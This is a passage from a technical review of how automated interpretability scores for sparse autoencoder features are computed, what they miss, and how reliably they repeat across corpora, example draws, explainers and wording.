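A score of 0.857 is therefore only halfway between the score for refusing every window and a perfect score. Either kind of mistake lowers plain accuracy by 1/14, or 0.071. A missed active window lowers balanced accuracy by 0.125, while a false acceptance lowers it by 0.05.

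Whether a judge would drift towards "no" depends partly on what it is told about the mix of active and inactive windows. In Karvonen and colleagues' description, it receives the explanation and the shuffled windows, but not the number of active ones. *DLM-Scope* (2026) prints a similar prompt, which allows the answer "None" and warns the judge not to read the explanation too narrowly. This prompt doesn't give the number of active passages either, but its sample answer, "2, 9, 10, 12", lists four, which is the combined number of top and importance-weighted windows in SAEBench. A judge influenced by the sample would tend to choose four windows, which would help if it already had a rough idea of which ones were more likely to be active.

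The number of active windows can also differ from four. A window counts as active if the feature's activity there exceeds 1% of its highest recorded value, and a random window can pass that threshold by chance. This has little effect for rare features. But for a feature active on 5% of tokens, about 66% of random 21-token windows would contain at least one active token, assuming for simplicity that those tokens are scattered independently. The test set would then have between ten and eleven active windows on average, and always answering "no" would score about 0.24. This baseline therefore varies with how often a feature is active, and an average score over 1,000 features doesn't show that variation.

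It also changes when a tester alters the mixture. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses the SAEBench procedure with Qwen3-32B as the judge, and reports a test set of 2 top, 10 importance-weighted and 2 random windows. This may be an error in the write-up, since SAEBench uses 2 importance-weighted and 10 random windows. If it is accurate, at least 12 of the 14 windows are active, and a judge that always answers "yes" scores at least 0.857, as much as the careful judge in the table. Balanced accuracy would have made the two versions comparable by giving both a baseline of 0.5.

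### Purity

Detection checks the judge's verdicts against the feature's recorded activity. Purity instead uses the judge's ratings as the reference. The judge rates how well a passage matches an explanation as 0, 1 or 2, without predicting any activity. The tester then checks whether the feature is most active on the passages that match.

The score comes from *FADE* (2025), which also presents three others: responsiveness, clarity and faithfulness. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that responsiveness uses the same ratings as the context identification score. Clarity measures whether a language model, given only the explanation, can write text that activates the feature. Faithfulness measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model that contains it produce text matching the explanation.

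In van der Ben and colleagues' version, purity is an average precision. The tester ranks the passages from most to least active and goes down the list. At each matching passage, the tester notes what share of the passages so far have matched, and finally averages those shares:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k\,:\,\text{passage } k \text{ matches}} \frac{\text{matches among the first } k}{k}$$

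where $R$ is the number of matching passages. Suppose a tester counts only ratings of 2 as matches, and that passages 1, 2 and 4 out of six match "measured quantities in instructions". The shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, which gives 0.92. If the three matching passages were at the bottom of the list, the shares would be 1/4, 2/5 and 3/6, and the purity would fall to 0.38.

The purity expected by chance depends on the sample. In a large sample, a feature unrelated to the explanation would score about the share of passages that match the explanation, so 0.5 if half of them do and 0.01 if one in a hundred does. A purity of 0.6 is therefore only slightly above chance in the first sample but far above it in the second. Scoring requires one short rating per passage, and a tester could reuse the ratings for any other feature with the same explanation.

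### Contrastive and sort evaluations

The tests that Anthropic published in August 2024 don't use a written explanation. The judge gets passages that activate the feature, along with the activation strength on the top tokens, and has to infer from these what the feature responds to.

Researchers often found what looked like a feature for a concept such as flowers, then saw it activate on a description of one flower but not another. To measure how often this happens, Anthropic built a contrastive evaluation from a list of about a hundred concepts, including sarcasm, the placebo effect and a cake recipe. For each concept, a language model writes one sentence that involves it and another that is as similar as possible but does not. The tester looks for features that are active on only one sentence of a pair. The judge reads the feature's example passages, reasons step by step and predicts which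 sentence activated the feature.

Guessing is right half the time. Anthropic computes the share of correct answers in two ways, either counting all cases equally or weighting each by the strength of the feature's activity:

$$\text{weighted accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $w_i$ is the feature's activity on the sentence divided by its maximum over the SAE's training data. If the judge is right about a case with weight 0.9 and wrong about one with weight 0.1, the plain score is 0.5 and the weighted score is 0.9. Weighting raises the scores of features that are clear when strongly active and erratic otherwise.

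In the sort evaluation, the judge sees examples for two features and a single new passage, and says which feature the passage is more likely to activate. Chance accuracy is again 50%. The difficulty depends almost entirely on how the tester pairs the features. The recipe feature is trivial to distinguish from one for Arabic script, but harder to distinguish from one for cooking times. Anthropic designed the test partly because dictionaries contain clusters of closely related features, but one of the scores it later used came from randomly selected pairs, most of which will be easy to tell apart.

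Both tests need long prompts full of examples and a written chain of reasoning for every answer, so each answer takes more computation than in detection, where the answer is just a 1 or a 0. Anthropic used the tests to compare six SAE designs and concluded that the newer designs beat the original. The differences among the newer designs were too small for the tests to measure reliably.

### Intruder detection

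Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, go furthest in removing the explanation. They call a feature interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and tell passages that activate it from passages that don't, even if no one can put the meaning into words. Their test adapts the odd-one-out task from research on topic models.

For each trial, the tester sorts the passages that activate a feature into deciles by activation strength and draws four passages from one decile. A fifth passage, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. All five are 32 tokens long. The tester marks the tokens on which the feature is active in the four genuine passages, and marks random tokens in the intruder, matching the average number marked in the other four, rounded down. The judge then tries to identify the intruder. The feature's score is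 the judge's accuracy averaged over the deciles, and random guessing would give 20%.

In each trial, the judge reads about 160 tokens of passages, plus instructions and some made-up practice examples. There is no added cost for writing explanations. But weak judges do poorly; Llama 3.1 8B, for example, found the intruder only 27% of the time.

People can take the same test, so Paulo and Belrose checked the language model's answers against human ones, which they regard as the gold standard. They did the human trials themselves, on 56 features from SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They did not know which decile a trial came from, and they mixed the features so that they could learn little from earlier trials.

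People found the intruder in 65% of trials. If they guessed at random among the five options whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, they recognised it in about 56% of trials, since 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.2 ≈ 0.65. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features in much the same order as the humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Its scores were mostly lower than the humans', which Paulo and Belrose take as a good sign, because a judge that relied on patterns too convoluted for people would have scored higher. The Pearson correlation with the human scores was 0.84 for Claude, 0.83 for Gemini Flash 2.0, 0.78 for QwQ 32B, 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's scores had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with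 theirs.

This is better evidence for a language-model judge than most feature tests have, but the sample is small. A person usually saw 10 to 20 trials per feature, which gives a standard error of 11 to 15 percentage points for a feature with a true accuracy of 65%, so the human scores are rough. In the 40-feature comparison, each feature had only three to five trials. The people were researchers who had designed the test, so ordinary readers might do worse, and they worked on one small model.

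Strong activity is easier to interpret than weak activity. Human accuracy was 78% on the highest deciles, and accuracy on the top decile was up to 20% higher than on the bottom decile. Accuracy on the bottom decile was still well above chance, and it exceeded 75% for the most interpretable features, so for those features at least, weak activity isn't just noise.

In a further experiment, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. If a feature marked only the presence or absence of one thing, its deciles would look alike and the judge would have to guess. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a bottom-decile passage among four top-decile ones 51% of the time. It picked out a top-decile passage among four bottom-decile ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than the 20% expected from guessing. The two tasks should have been about equally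 easy if the feature measured the degree of a single quality. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features cannot be both all-or-nothing and about a single thing.

### What the tester has to choose

Two testers can follow the same named procedure but make different choices about examples, length, negatives and judge. According to van der Ben and colleagues, these choices together affect scores more than the SAE's design does. Chen found that the placement of marks in some test sets gives away the answers.

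The score depends first on which examples the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature for which the passages that activate it most strongly all concern buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. An explainer shown only those passages wrote an explanation about buffers that scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. An explainer shown passages from the whole range of activity added "buff" and the television heroine Buffy, and its explanation scored 0.95 and 0.93. For a feature about food, the strongest passages worked better. They led to an explanation that scored 0.89 on both tests, while the whole range led to a confused explanation about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57 and 0.54. On average, the whole range worked better. A tester who also scores only on the strongest passages would miss this difference, because the narrow explanation fits those passages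 well.

Passages are short, at 17 tokens in the Neuronpedia runs, 21 in SAEBench and 32 in Paulo and colleagues' work. Paulo and colleagues found that changing the length of the examples made little difference to their scores, but they expect their procedure to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text. For example, 17 tokens around "200 grams" may not be enough to tell whether the sentence is an instruction.

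The choice of inactive passages can determine which explanation scores higher. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a test has ten active passages, five of each kind, and ten inactive ones. The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. If the inactive passages are random web text, probably none of them contains "stop", so the broad explanation gets a balanced accuracy of 1. The narrow one doesn't cover the five passages with "won't" and gets 0.75. If all ten inactive passages instead contain "stop" in other phrases, such as "bus stop", the broad explanation wrongly matches all of them and drops to 0.5, while the narrow one stays at 0.75.

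Most testers use random negatives because they are easy to get. EleutherAI tried harder negatives, taken from passages that activate features with similar directions, but put the results in an appendix because it had not properly accounted for features that are active together. As dictionaries grow and their features become more specific, tests with random negatives will detect fewer overly broad explanations.

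In Paulo and colleagues' tests, smaller judges gave lower fuzzing and detection scores, although Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar scores to each other. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini's answers matched human ones 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. Such a gap would be expected if most passages were easy to reject. GPT-5's scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at between 0.81 and 0.94, depending on the SAE method.

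Finally, researchers have to decide how high a score must be for a feature to count as interpretable. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies intruder detection to a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, and calls a feature interpretable if the judge finds the intruder at least half the time. Each feature gets at least 24 trials, so a judge who guessed would reach that level at most once in a thousand cases. Under a looser rule, requiring only a score significantly above chance at the usual 5% level, 61 of the 141 features would have passed. With 42 trials, the median in that study, a feature can pass the looser rule even if the judge picks the wrong passage in about two trials out of three.

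## What identifying contexts captures and what it leaves out

Suppose the recipe feature gets a high detection score, clearly above a suitable null control. A judge can then use the explanation "measured quantities in instructions" to tell which test passages activate the feature. The score does not show whether the feature is active on other passages that fit the explanation, what its weak activity means, whether the pattern holds in different text, or whether the model uses the feature.

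### Missed cases

A detection test mostly checks whether passages that activated the feature fit the explanation. It can also check whether text that fits the explanation activates the feature, but only if a randomly chosen passage happens to fit, which is rare for most features.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, work out how rare. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", so half of the explanation is wrong. OpenAI's original simulation score used ten passages, five with the strongest activity and five random. If a share $n$ of the passages in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one random passage exposes the mistake is

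$$1 - (1 - n)^5 \approx 5n$$

If a type of passage makes up one in a thousand, the test has a 0.5% chance of sampling it. SAEBench's ten random windows would raise that chance to 1%. Averaging over 1,000 features does not help, because the test has the same blind spot for each of them.

Huang and colleagues therefore looked for cases where the explanations were wrong. They took 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6% of the 300,000 that OpenAI had explained. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. Only 64% of these activated the neuron. For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The explanations also covered only 50% of the strings in a large corpus that activated the neurons.

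The explanations did better than chance. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56, while randomly paired explanations and neurons scored zero. But F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so among these neurons a higher simulation score was no sign of a better explanation. All 300 neurons had simulation scores above 0.8, and a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation, so the simulation score may still separate good explanations from terrible ones.

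If an explanation predicts that a neuron will activate on "Thursday" and it doesn't, the explanation may be too broad, or the neuron may miss some examples of what it represents. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) isolates the second problem by not using an explanation. GPT-4.1-mini is given 15 short passages that activate a feature and writes ten new ones that share whatever the originals have in common. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of new passages that activate it. When the prompt also included automatically generated explanations, the new passages were less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many explanations were too general.

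In a dictionary of about a million units trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so some of the 82 may have had low results by chance. If the texts were independent, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would be active on five or fewer about 3% of the time. Chance can hardly explain the 23, because such a feature would be active on two or fewer texts in less than one case in 10,000.

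The generated texts could be at fault instead. To check, annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with passages that did activate it. The set also included controls, and the annotators didn't know which texts were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the originals, against 83% for real activating passages, so most of the failures seem to come from the features. But eight high-scoring features had a sensitivity of zero, and for three of them the generated texts may have failed because they began with the word that was supposed to activate the feature.

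Only about 6% of the high-scoring features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. This is reassuring, but the figure covers only fairly common features that still activate on short passages. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature with fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens, and any that stayed inactive on more than 10% of its own passages once they were shortened. These rules removed almost 80% of the features sampled from the million-unit dictionary.

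Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 units to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. The decline remained after a correction for how often features are active, and it also appeared in smaller dictionaries of seven designs. The exclusion rules removed 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger one. If the excluded features are less sensitive than the rest, the decline across all features is steeper than the one measured.

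One likely reason features miss cases is that specialised units activate in place of general ones. For example, a unit for "short" may activate while the unit for words starting with S stays inactive. Larger dictionaries have more specialised units, but they also tend to reconstruct activations better and get higher automated interpretability scores. A researcher who chooses a dictionary by those measures may therefore choose one whose features miss more cases.

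### Weak activity

Specificity is the share of a feature's activity that occurs where the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues measured it for four features of Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each feature on a scale from 0 (the explanation is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the explanation cleanly identifies the activating text).

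Passages where a feature was strongly active fitted its explanation very well, but the ratings fell as activity weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. The transit feature was strongly active on trains, ferries and tunnels, but also weakly active on mechanical instructions about which holes to use for particular parts. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature was also less specific where it was weakly active.

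Templeton and colleagues list several possible causes. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The SAE may separate features poorly, or other directions may interfere. The explanation may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only where activity is weak. Nothing is wrong with the feature if activation strength reflects confidence, but if the explanation is wrong, the feature's score on strong passages is too high. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which cause is responsible.

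Templeton and colleagues argue that very weak activity probably means little, and that setting it to zero can improve specificity without much harm to reconstruction. They add that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. That is a fair reason to care less about weak activity when studying the model's behaviour, but it does not help someone who uses the feature as a detector and counts any activity as a hit. The four features are also a favourable sample, because Templeton and colleagues chose them for their straightforward interpretations.

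Common tests mostly leave out weak activations. SAEBench, for example, is more likely to sample passages where the feature is strongly active, so a score of 0.9 mainly describes the strong end of the feature's range.

### Other kinds of text

A description can fit every passage in a corpus and still fail on other text. Researchers who analysed BERT, an early language model, found in 2021 that a single neuron could appear to encode one simple concept when it encoded something far more complex. The same happened with directions that combine many neurons, so there is no obvious reason SAE features would avoid this problem. It arose partly from the geometry of BERT's internal space and partly because common collections of text cover only a narrow slice of possible English sentences.

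If a tester ran the recipe feature on a cookery website, every active passage would come from a recipe, and "recipes" would be a perfect explanation. "Laboratory protocols" would do just as well on a collection of chemistry papers. Holding back some passages for the judge doesn't solve this, because they normally come from the same corpus as the passages the explainer read. "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" recommends testing an interpretation on several datasets.

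A tester can also write new text to decide between interpretations. Templeton and colleagues did this with a feature that was active on a misspelled variable name in Python code. The feature was also active on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive on typos in English prose, which ruled out a general typo detector. But it was active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so "typos in code" was too narrow. The researchers concluded that it responds to a broad variety of errors in code, and noted that other features probably cover some kinds of error. Another hundred random passages would probably have contained none of these cases.

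### What the model does with the feature

The usual automated procedure writes an explanation from activating text, with no information about how the feature affects the model's output. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopts a definition under which a part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active on instances of the concept and if changing it changes the role the concept plays in the output. Context identification tests only the first condition.

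Huang and colleagues tested the other condition on neurons by swapping activity between inputs. Suppose a model correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The tester reruns the model on the same text, but sets one neuron to the activity it had on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001.

No single neuron changed the model's behaviour in this way on any task the researchers tried. They then swapped groups of neurons in tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places. Groups chosen because their neurons had high-scoring explanations about the right concept generally did no better than random groups, though explanations about numbers were a partial exception. Groups chosen directly by activity, because their neurons were active on the relevant words and quiet on others, did far better. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons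 by this criterion accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

So a neuron's activity on the right words was informative about its causal role, but the scored explanations seem to have lost much of that information. These explanations predicted activity only moderately well, so the result doesn't show what would happen with accurate ones. It is also limited to neurons, which are often polysemantic, in a model from 2019. SAE features can do better. When Templeton and colleagues amplified the features they had selected, the model's output changed in ways that matched interpretations based on contexts alone.

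### Locating the fault with four measures

A tester can't tell from a single score which of these gaps is present, so *FADE* scores the match between a feature and its explanation in four ways.

| Measure | What the tester does | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Has a language model write texts from the explanation, then compares the feature's activity on them with its activity on ordinary text | The explanation is wrong or imprecise, or the feature misses cases |
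| Responsiveness | Has a judge rate natural passages, then compares activity on those that contain the concept with activity on those that don't | Activity depends little on the concept |
| Purity | Ranks the same rated passages by activity | The feature is also strongly active on other things |
| Faithfulness | Changes the feature's activity and counts how many of the model's outputs express the concept | The feature has little of the expected effect on output |

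Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. The tester compares every passage that contains the concept with every passage that doesn't, and finds the share of pairs $p$ in which the one with the concept has the higher activity:

$$G = |2p - 1|$$

If three passages with the concept have activities of 6, 4 and 1, and three without it have 3, 2 and 0.5, the passage with the concept has the higher activity in seven of the nine pairs, and $G$ is 0.56. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that is consistently less active on the concept scores as high as one that is consistently more active.

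For faithfulness, the tester sets the feature to zero and records the share of outputs that express the concept, $R_0$. The tester then tries several levels of activity and takes the highest share, $R_{\max}$:

$$F = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

If 10% of outputs express the concept when the feature's activity is set to zero and 28% do at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.18/0.9 = 0.2. Faithfulness does not measure whether the altered output is still grammatical, and it is poorly suited to features that suppress a concept.

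Combinations of scores are more informative than the separate scores. One feature was active on the idiom "under someone's belt", but its explanation was only "belt". Its responsiveness and purity were high because the passages that activated it contained the word "belt". Its clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts produces sentences about clothing, which don't contain the idiom. Another feature was strongly active on the word "each" but also on many unrelated words, which lowered both its clarity and its purity.

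Low clarity may result from a problem with either the explanation or the feature. Tian and colleagues' test can help to tell which. If a model wrote new texts from the belt feature's own examples, it would probably use the idiom and the feature would probably be active, which would indicate that the problem is in the explanation.

Simulation scores miss some of these faults. *FADE* examined explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and found many with high simulation scores but low purity. Selecting the top 10% by simulation score improved clarity and responsiveness only slightly, and it lowered purity.

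When dictionary size rose from 16,000 to 65,000 units, average clarity also fell, from 0.57 to 0.46 with *FADE*'s own explanations and from 0.43 to 0.29 with those on Neuronpedia. *FADE* suggests that larger dictionaries divide concepts so finely that an explainer struggles to put them into words. The decline in sensitivity may be another cause, because a feature that misses cases will have low clarity even with a perfect explanation.

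### Whether capable models have clearer features

If better models had features that people find easier to identify, a capability score would tell us something about interpretability. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested this on vision models, with people as the judges. The researchers trained SAEs on six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled images, and the other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. The researchers tested about 6,000 features and collected more than 15,000 responses. They analysed 13,400 of these, from the 377 people who passed their quality checks.

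Colin and colleagues began by checking the null baseline of an older test, in which people see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which carry little information about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, because people could rule out an answer by seeing what the unit does not respond to. The older test had ranked ResNet-50 ahead, by 83% to 80%. However, ViT-B/32 scored about 26 points above its baseline, while ResNet-50 scored about 23 points above its own.

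In their own tests, people locate a feature or describe it, so there is no wrong option to eliminate. Each person first sees a synthetic image and nine natural images that activate the feature, with heatmaps showing where it is active. In the localizability test, the person clicks where the feature should be active in a new image. In the semanticity test, the person describes the feature in words. A separate image-and-text model then scores how well the description matches the images, and a text model scores how closely different people's descriptions agree.

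On the localizability scale, a click at a place with average activity scores 0.5. If 70% of the image is below average, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75 because it is halfway between the 70th and 100th percentiles. Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but random clicks would average 0.40 in this example, because 70% of them would fall below average activity, with a mean score of 0.25, and 30% above it, with a mean of 0.75. The true chance level therefore still varies with the shape of the heatmap, although the models' scores are far above it.

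The supervised ViT-B scored 86 out of 100 on localizability. CLIP and DINOv3 scored about 80, and SigLIP and DINOv2 about 71. All four foundation models also scored below ViT-B on both measures of semanticity. People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 came last on localizability and on agreement between descriptions, so people can be confident in a description that is wrong.

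No measure of interpretability correlated significantly with performance on image classification, on dividing an image into labelled regions, or on grouping the parts of an object. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent, but six models are too few to establish that. With six models, a correlation must be above about 0.8 in size to be significant, and all six correlations with classification and region labelling were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. The data count against the hope that more capable models have clearer features, but they are compatible with either independence or a real trade-off.

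The best predictor of localizability was how concentrated a feature's activity is within an image, with a correlation of 0.91. A feature that is active on one small region gives people something definite to point at. DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, scored well above DINOv2 on localizability.

### Why describe inputs at all

Descriptions of inputs are still useful, and they are what matters to someone who uses the recipe feature as a detector. Tian and colleagues list exploring training data among the established uses of SAE features. Huang and colleagues, who are among the sternest critics of automatic explanations, still think these explanations can help researchers form hypotheses about a model's computations.

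Describing every feature by its effects instead would not be better either. *FADE* compared explanations based on the text that activates a feature with explanations based on the words the feature makes more likely in the output. The output-based explanations had higher faithfulness (0.29 against 0.21) but much lower clarity (0.38 against 0.57). Each kind better describes the side of the feature it is based on, so a researcher who wants to know both what activates a feature and what the feature does probably needs two descriptions.

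This defence justifies a score that ignores a feature's effects, but not one that ignores cases where the feature fails to activate. Suppose a company uses a feature for harmful requests to decide which conversations its staff should review. Even if every passage that activates the feature contains a harmful request, and a judge identifies those passages perfectly, a sensitivity of 0.5 means that half of the harmful requests will go unreviewed.

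## How much the score moves when the feature does not

Suppose a company finds ten candidate features for harmful requests and keeps the one with the highest detection score. If a different candidate would have scored highest on another sample of passages, the score didn't help the company choose. To find out how often this happens, van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time.

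They used two models: Pythia-160M, a small open research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model about fifty times larger. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment and computed four scores for each feature: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They varied four things:

- the corpus, which was the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or code from GitHub
- the random draw of examples, with five draws of ten passages from the 100 that activated the feature most
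- the explainer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation

Gemini Flash was the judge throughout. For comparison, they also scored three SAE designs with everything else held fixed.

For example, the explainer gave one Pythia feature almost the same description on all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. The explanation hardly changed, so the passages must have caused most of the variation in the simulation scores.

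### Two measures of repeatability

The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares how much features differ from each other with how much one feature's score varies when the tester repeats the test:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

By a common convention, 0.75 or more is good and less than 0.5 is poor.

Suppose three features are scored on two draws each, and get 0.9 and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, and 0.5 and 0.4. The two scores in each pair differ by 0.1, so the within-feature variance is 0.005. The features' averages are 0.85, 0.65 and 0.45, which have a variance of 0.04. Random movement alone would contribute half of 0.005 to that 0.04, so the between-feature variance is 0.0375 and the ICC is 0.0375/0.0425, or 0.88.

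Now suppose the scores are 0.73 and 0.63, 0.60 and 0.70, and 0.67 and 0.57. Each pair still differs by 0.1, but neighbouring averages are only 0.03 apart. The variance of the averages, 0.0009, is smaller than expected from random movement alone, so the estimated ICC is −0.47. The test is no noisier than before, but it can't rank features that are so alike.

The other measure is top-k overlap, which is the number of features on both of two "best" lists divided by the number on at least one. If two top-ten lists share four features, they contain 16 different features in total, so the overlap is 4/16 = 0.25. Two random lists of ten from 250 features would have an overlap of about 0.02, so 0.25 is about 12 times chance.

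### Changing the passages

The table gives the ICC for each change, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |

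Detection is the most reliable score overall, and its reliability is good when only the wording or the explainer changes. Fuzzing has poor reliability in every row, even when the new explanation means the same as the old one. No score is reliable when different passages are drawn. Simulation and purity then have reliabilities of about zero, and detection's is only slightly higher.

The top-ten lists barely overlap either. The published figures imply that lists from two draws shared, on average, fewer than one feature for simulation and detection, about one for purity, and two or three for fuzzing. The company with ten candidates would have chosen more or less at random.

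SAE design accounted for at most 3% of the variance in scores, except for detection on Apertus, where the paper's text gives 11% and its detailed breakdown gives 15%. The draw accounted for about half of the variance in simulation scores and over 60% in purity scores. The corpus accounted for about half of the variance in detection scores.

Even the exception, on Apertus, may have little to do with dictionary design. A BatchTopK dictionary, which keeps only the most active units across a batch of tokens, averaged 0.70 on detection, while the other two designs averaged 0.62. But the same dictionary averaged 0.62 in the experiment on explainers, which used the same corpus, explainer and judge. The two experiments may have included different kinds of features. Nearly half of the Apertus features that were active on the Pile sample had fewer than ten activating passages, and a rule on whether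 to include such features could change the average.

### Why averages repeat when single scores do not

Although individual detection scores moved, their average hardly did. Over the five draws it stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 for Pythia and at about 0.60 for Apertus. There is no conflict here, because independent errors partly cancel in an average. If one feature's score has a random error of size $\sigma$, the average over $n$ features has an error of about

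$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

On Pythia, a feature's detection score typically moved by about 0.05 from draw to draw. The average over 239 features therefore has an error of only about 0.003.

A capability benchmark's score is also stable because it averages over many questions. A single feature's score averages over only a few passages. If the judge is right 80% of the time on a feature, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with 20 passages and about 11 with the 14 that SAEBench uses. A feature that scores 0.9 may therefore be no better than one that scores 0.8.

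Averaging over features does not remove errors that affect all of them at once. Pythia's average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 over the five draws, and its average purity from 0.30 to 0.62. If each feature had had its own independent draw, the average simulation score should have moved by only about 0.02. Apertus had almost the same pattern, with its highest simulation average on the third draw and its lowest on the fifth. Each draw probably shared something across features, such as a random seed that picked the same positions from every ranked list of 100 passages. Someone who scored one design on the third draw and another on the fifth would have seen a large difference that had nothing to do with the designs.

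A stable average score is also of little use for comparing SAE designs if they all score alike. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained each of four designs five times with different random seeds. Each design's automated interpretability score stayed within about 0.01 across seeds, but the four averages were all between 0.930 and 0.931, so the score did not distinguish the designs.

Someone choosing between SAE designs therefore needs stable averages, which detection can provide if every design is tested on the same corpus with the same sampling and judge. Someone choosing one feature to steer with, or to monitor conversations with, needs that feature's own score to repeat. More passages can help with this. If errors are independent, a standard formula from test theory gives the reliability of an average over $m$ draws, where $r$ is the reliability of one:

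$$r_m = \frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

For detection on Pythia, the estimated reliability $r$ is 0.178, and reaching 0.75 would take 14 draws. On Apertus it would take about 40. The formula can't be used for simulation or purity because their estimated reliability is below zero.

### Checking the instability itself

Some of the corpus effect may be real. One Pythia feature was given an explanation about bacteria and infections on the Pile and one about computer viruses on GitHub code. Its simulation scores were similar, at 0.87 and 0.79, so it may well respond to a broader idea of infection that takes a different form in each corpus. A feature for laboratory protocols could also legitimately score well on chemistry papers and badly on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues point out that scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, and specialisation explains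 that disagreement less convincingly.

The low ICC for detection is also less worrying than it looks, because the features, like the second trio in the example above, scored so alike that one or two answers could reorder them. The test used ten active and ten inactive passages, so one changed answer moved the score by 0.05, about the same as the standard deviation between features on a given draw. Simulation has a worse problem, since a single feature's score typically moved by more than 0.3.

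Fuzzing may have failed because of how this study ran it. Average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 that guessing would give, so the explanations barely helped the judge. Paulo and colleagues' version gave much higher scores for some features and agreed with human ratings better than detection did. The result is good evidence against this version of fuzzing, but weaker evidence against fuzzing in general.

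There is a similar doubt about simulation, because the paper describes a judge that predicts activity token by token, but the prompt it prints has the judge give one number per text. If the researchers used that prompt, each correlation is calculated from a few texts instead of hundreds of tokens, and large swings in the score are to be expected.

The study also used only one judge, one layer per model and two explainers, and some of its estimates are very rough, such as the one for fuzzing on Pythia across explainers, which has a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.65. Gemini Flash both wrote and judged the paraphrases, which may have made the scores look more robust to wording than they are. When GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases instead, the ICC for purity on Pythia fell from 0.65 to 0.46, though the ICC for detection stayed above 0.8.

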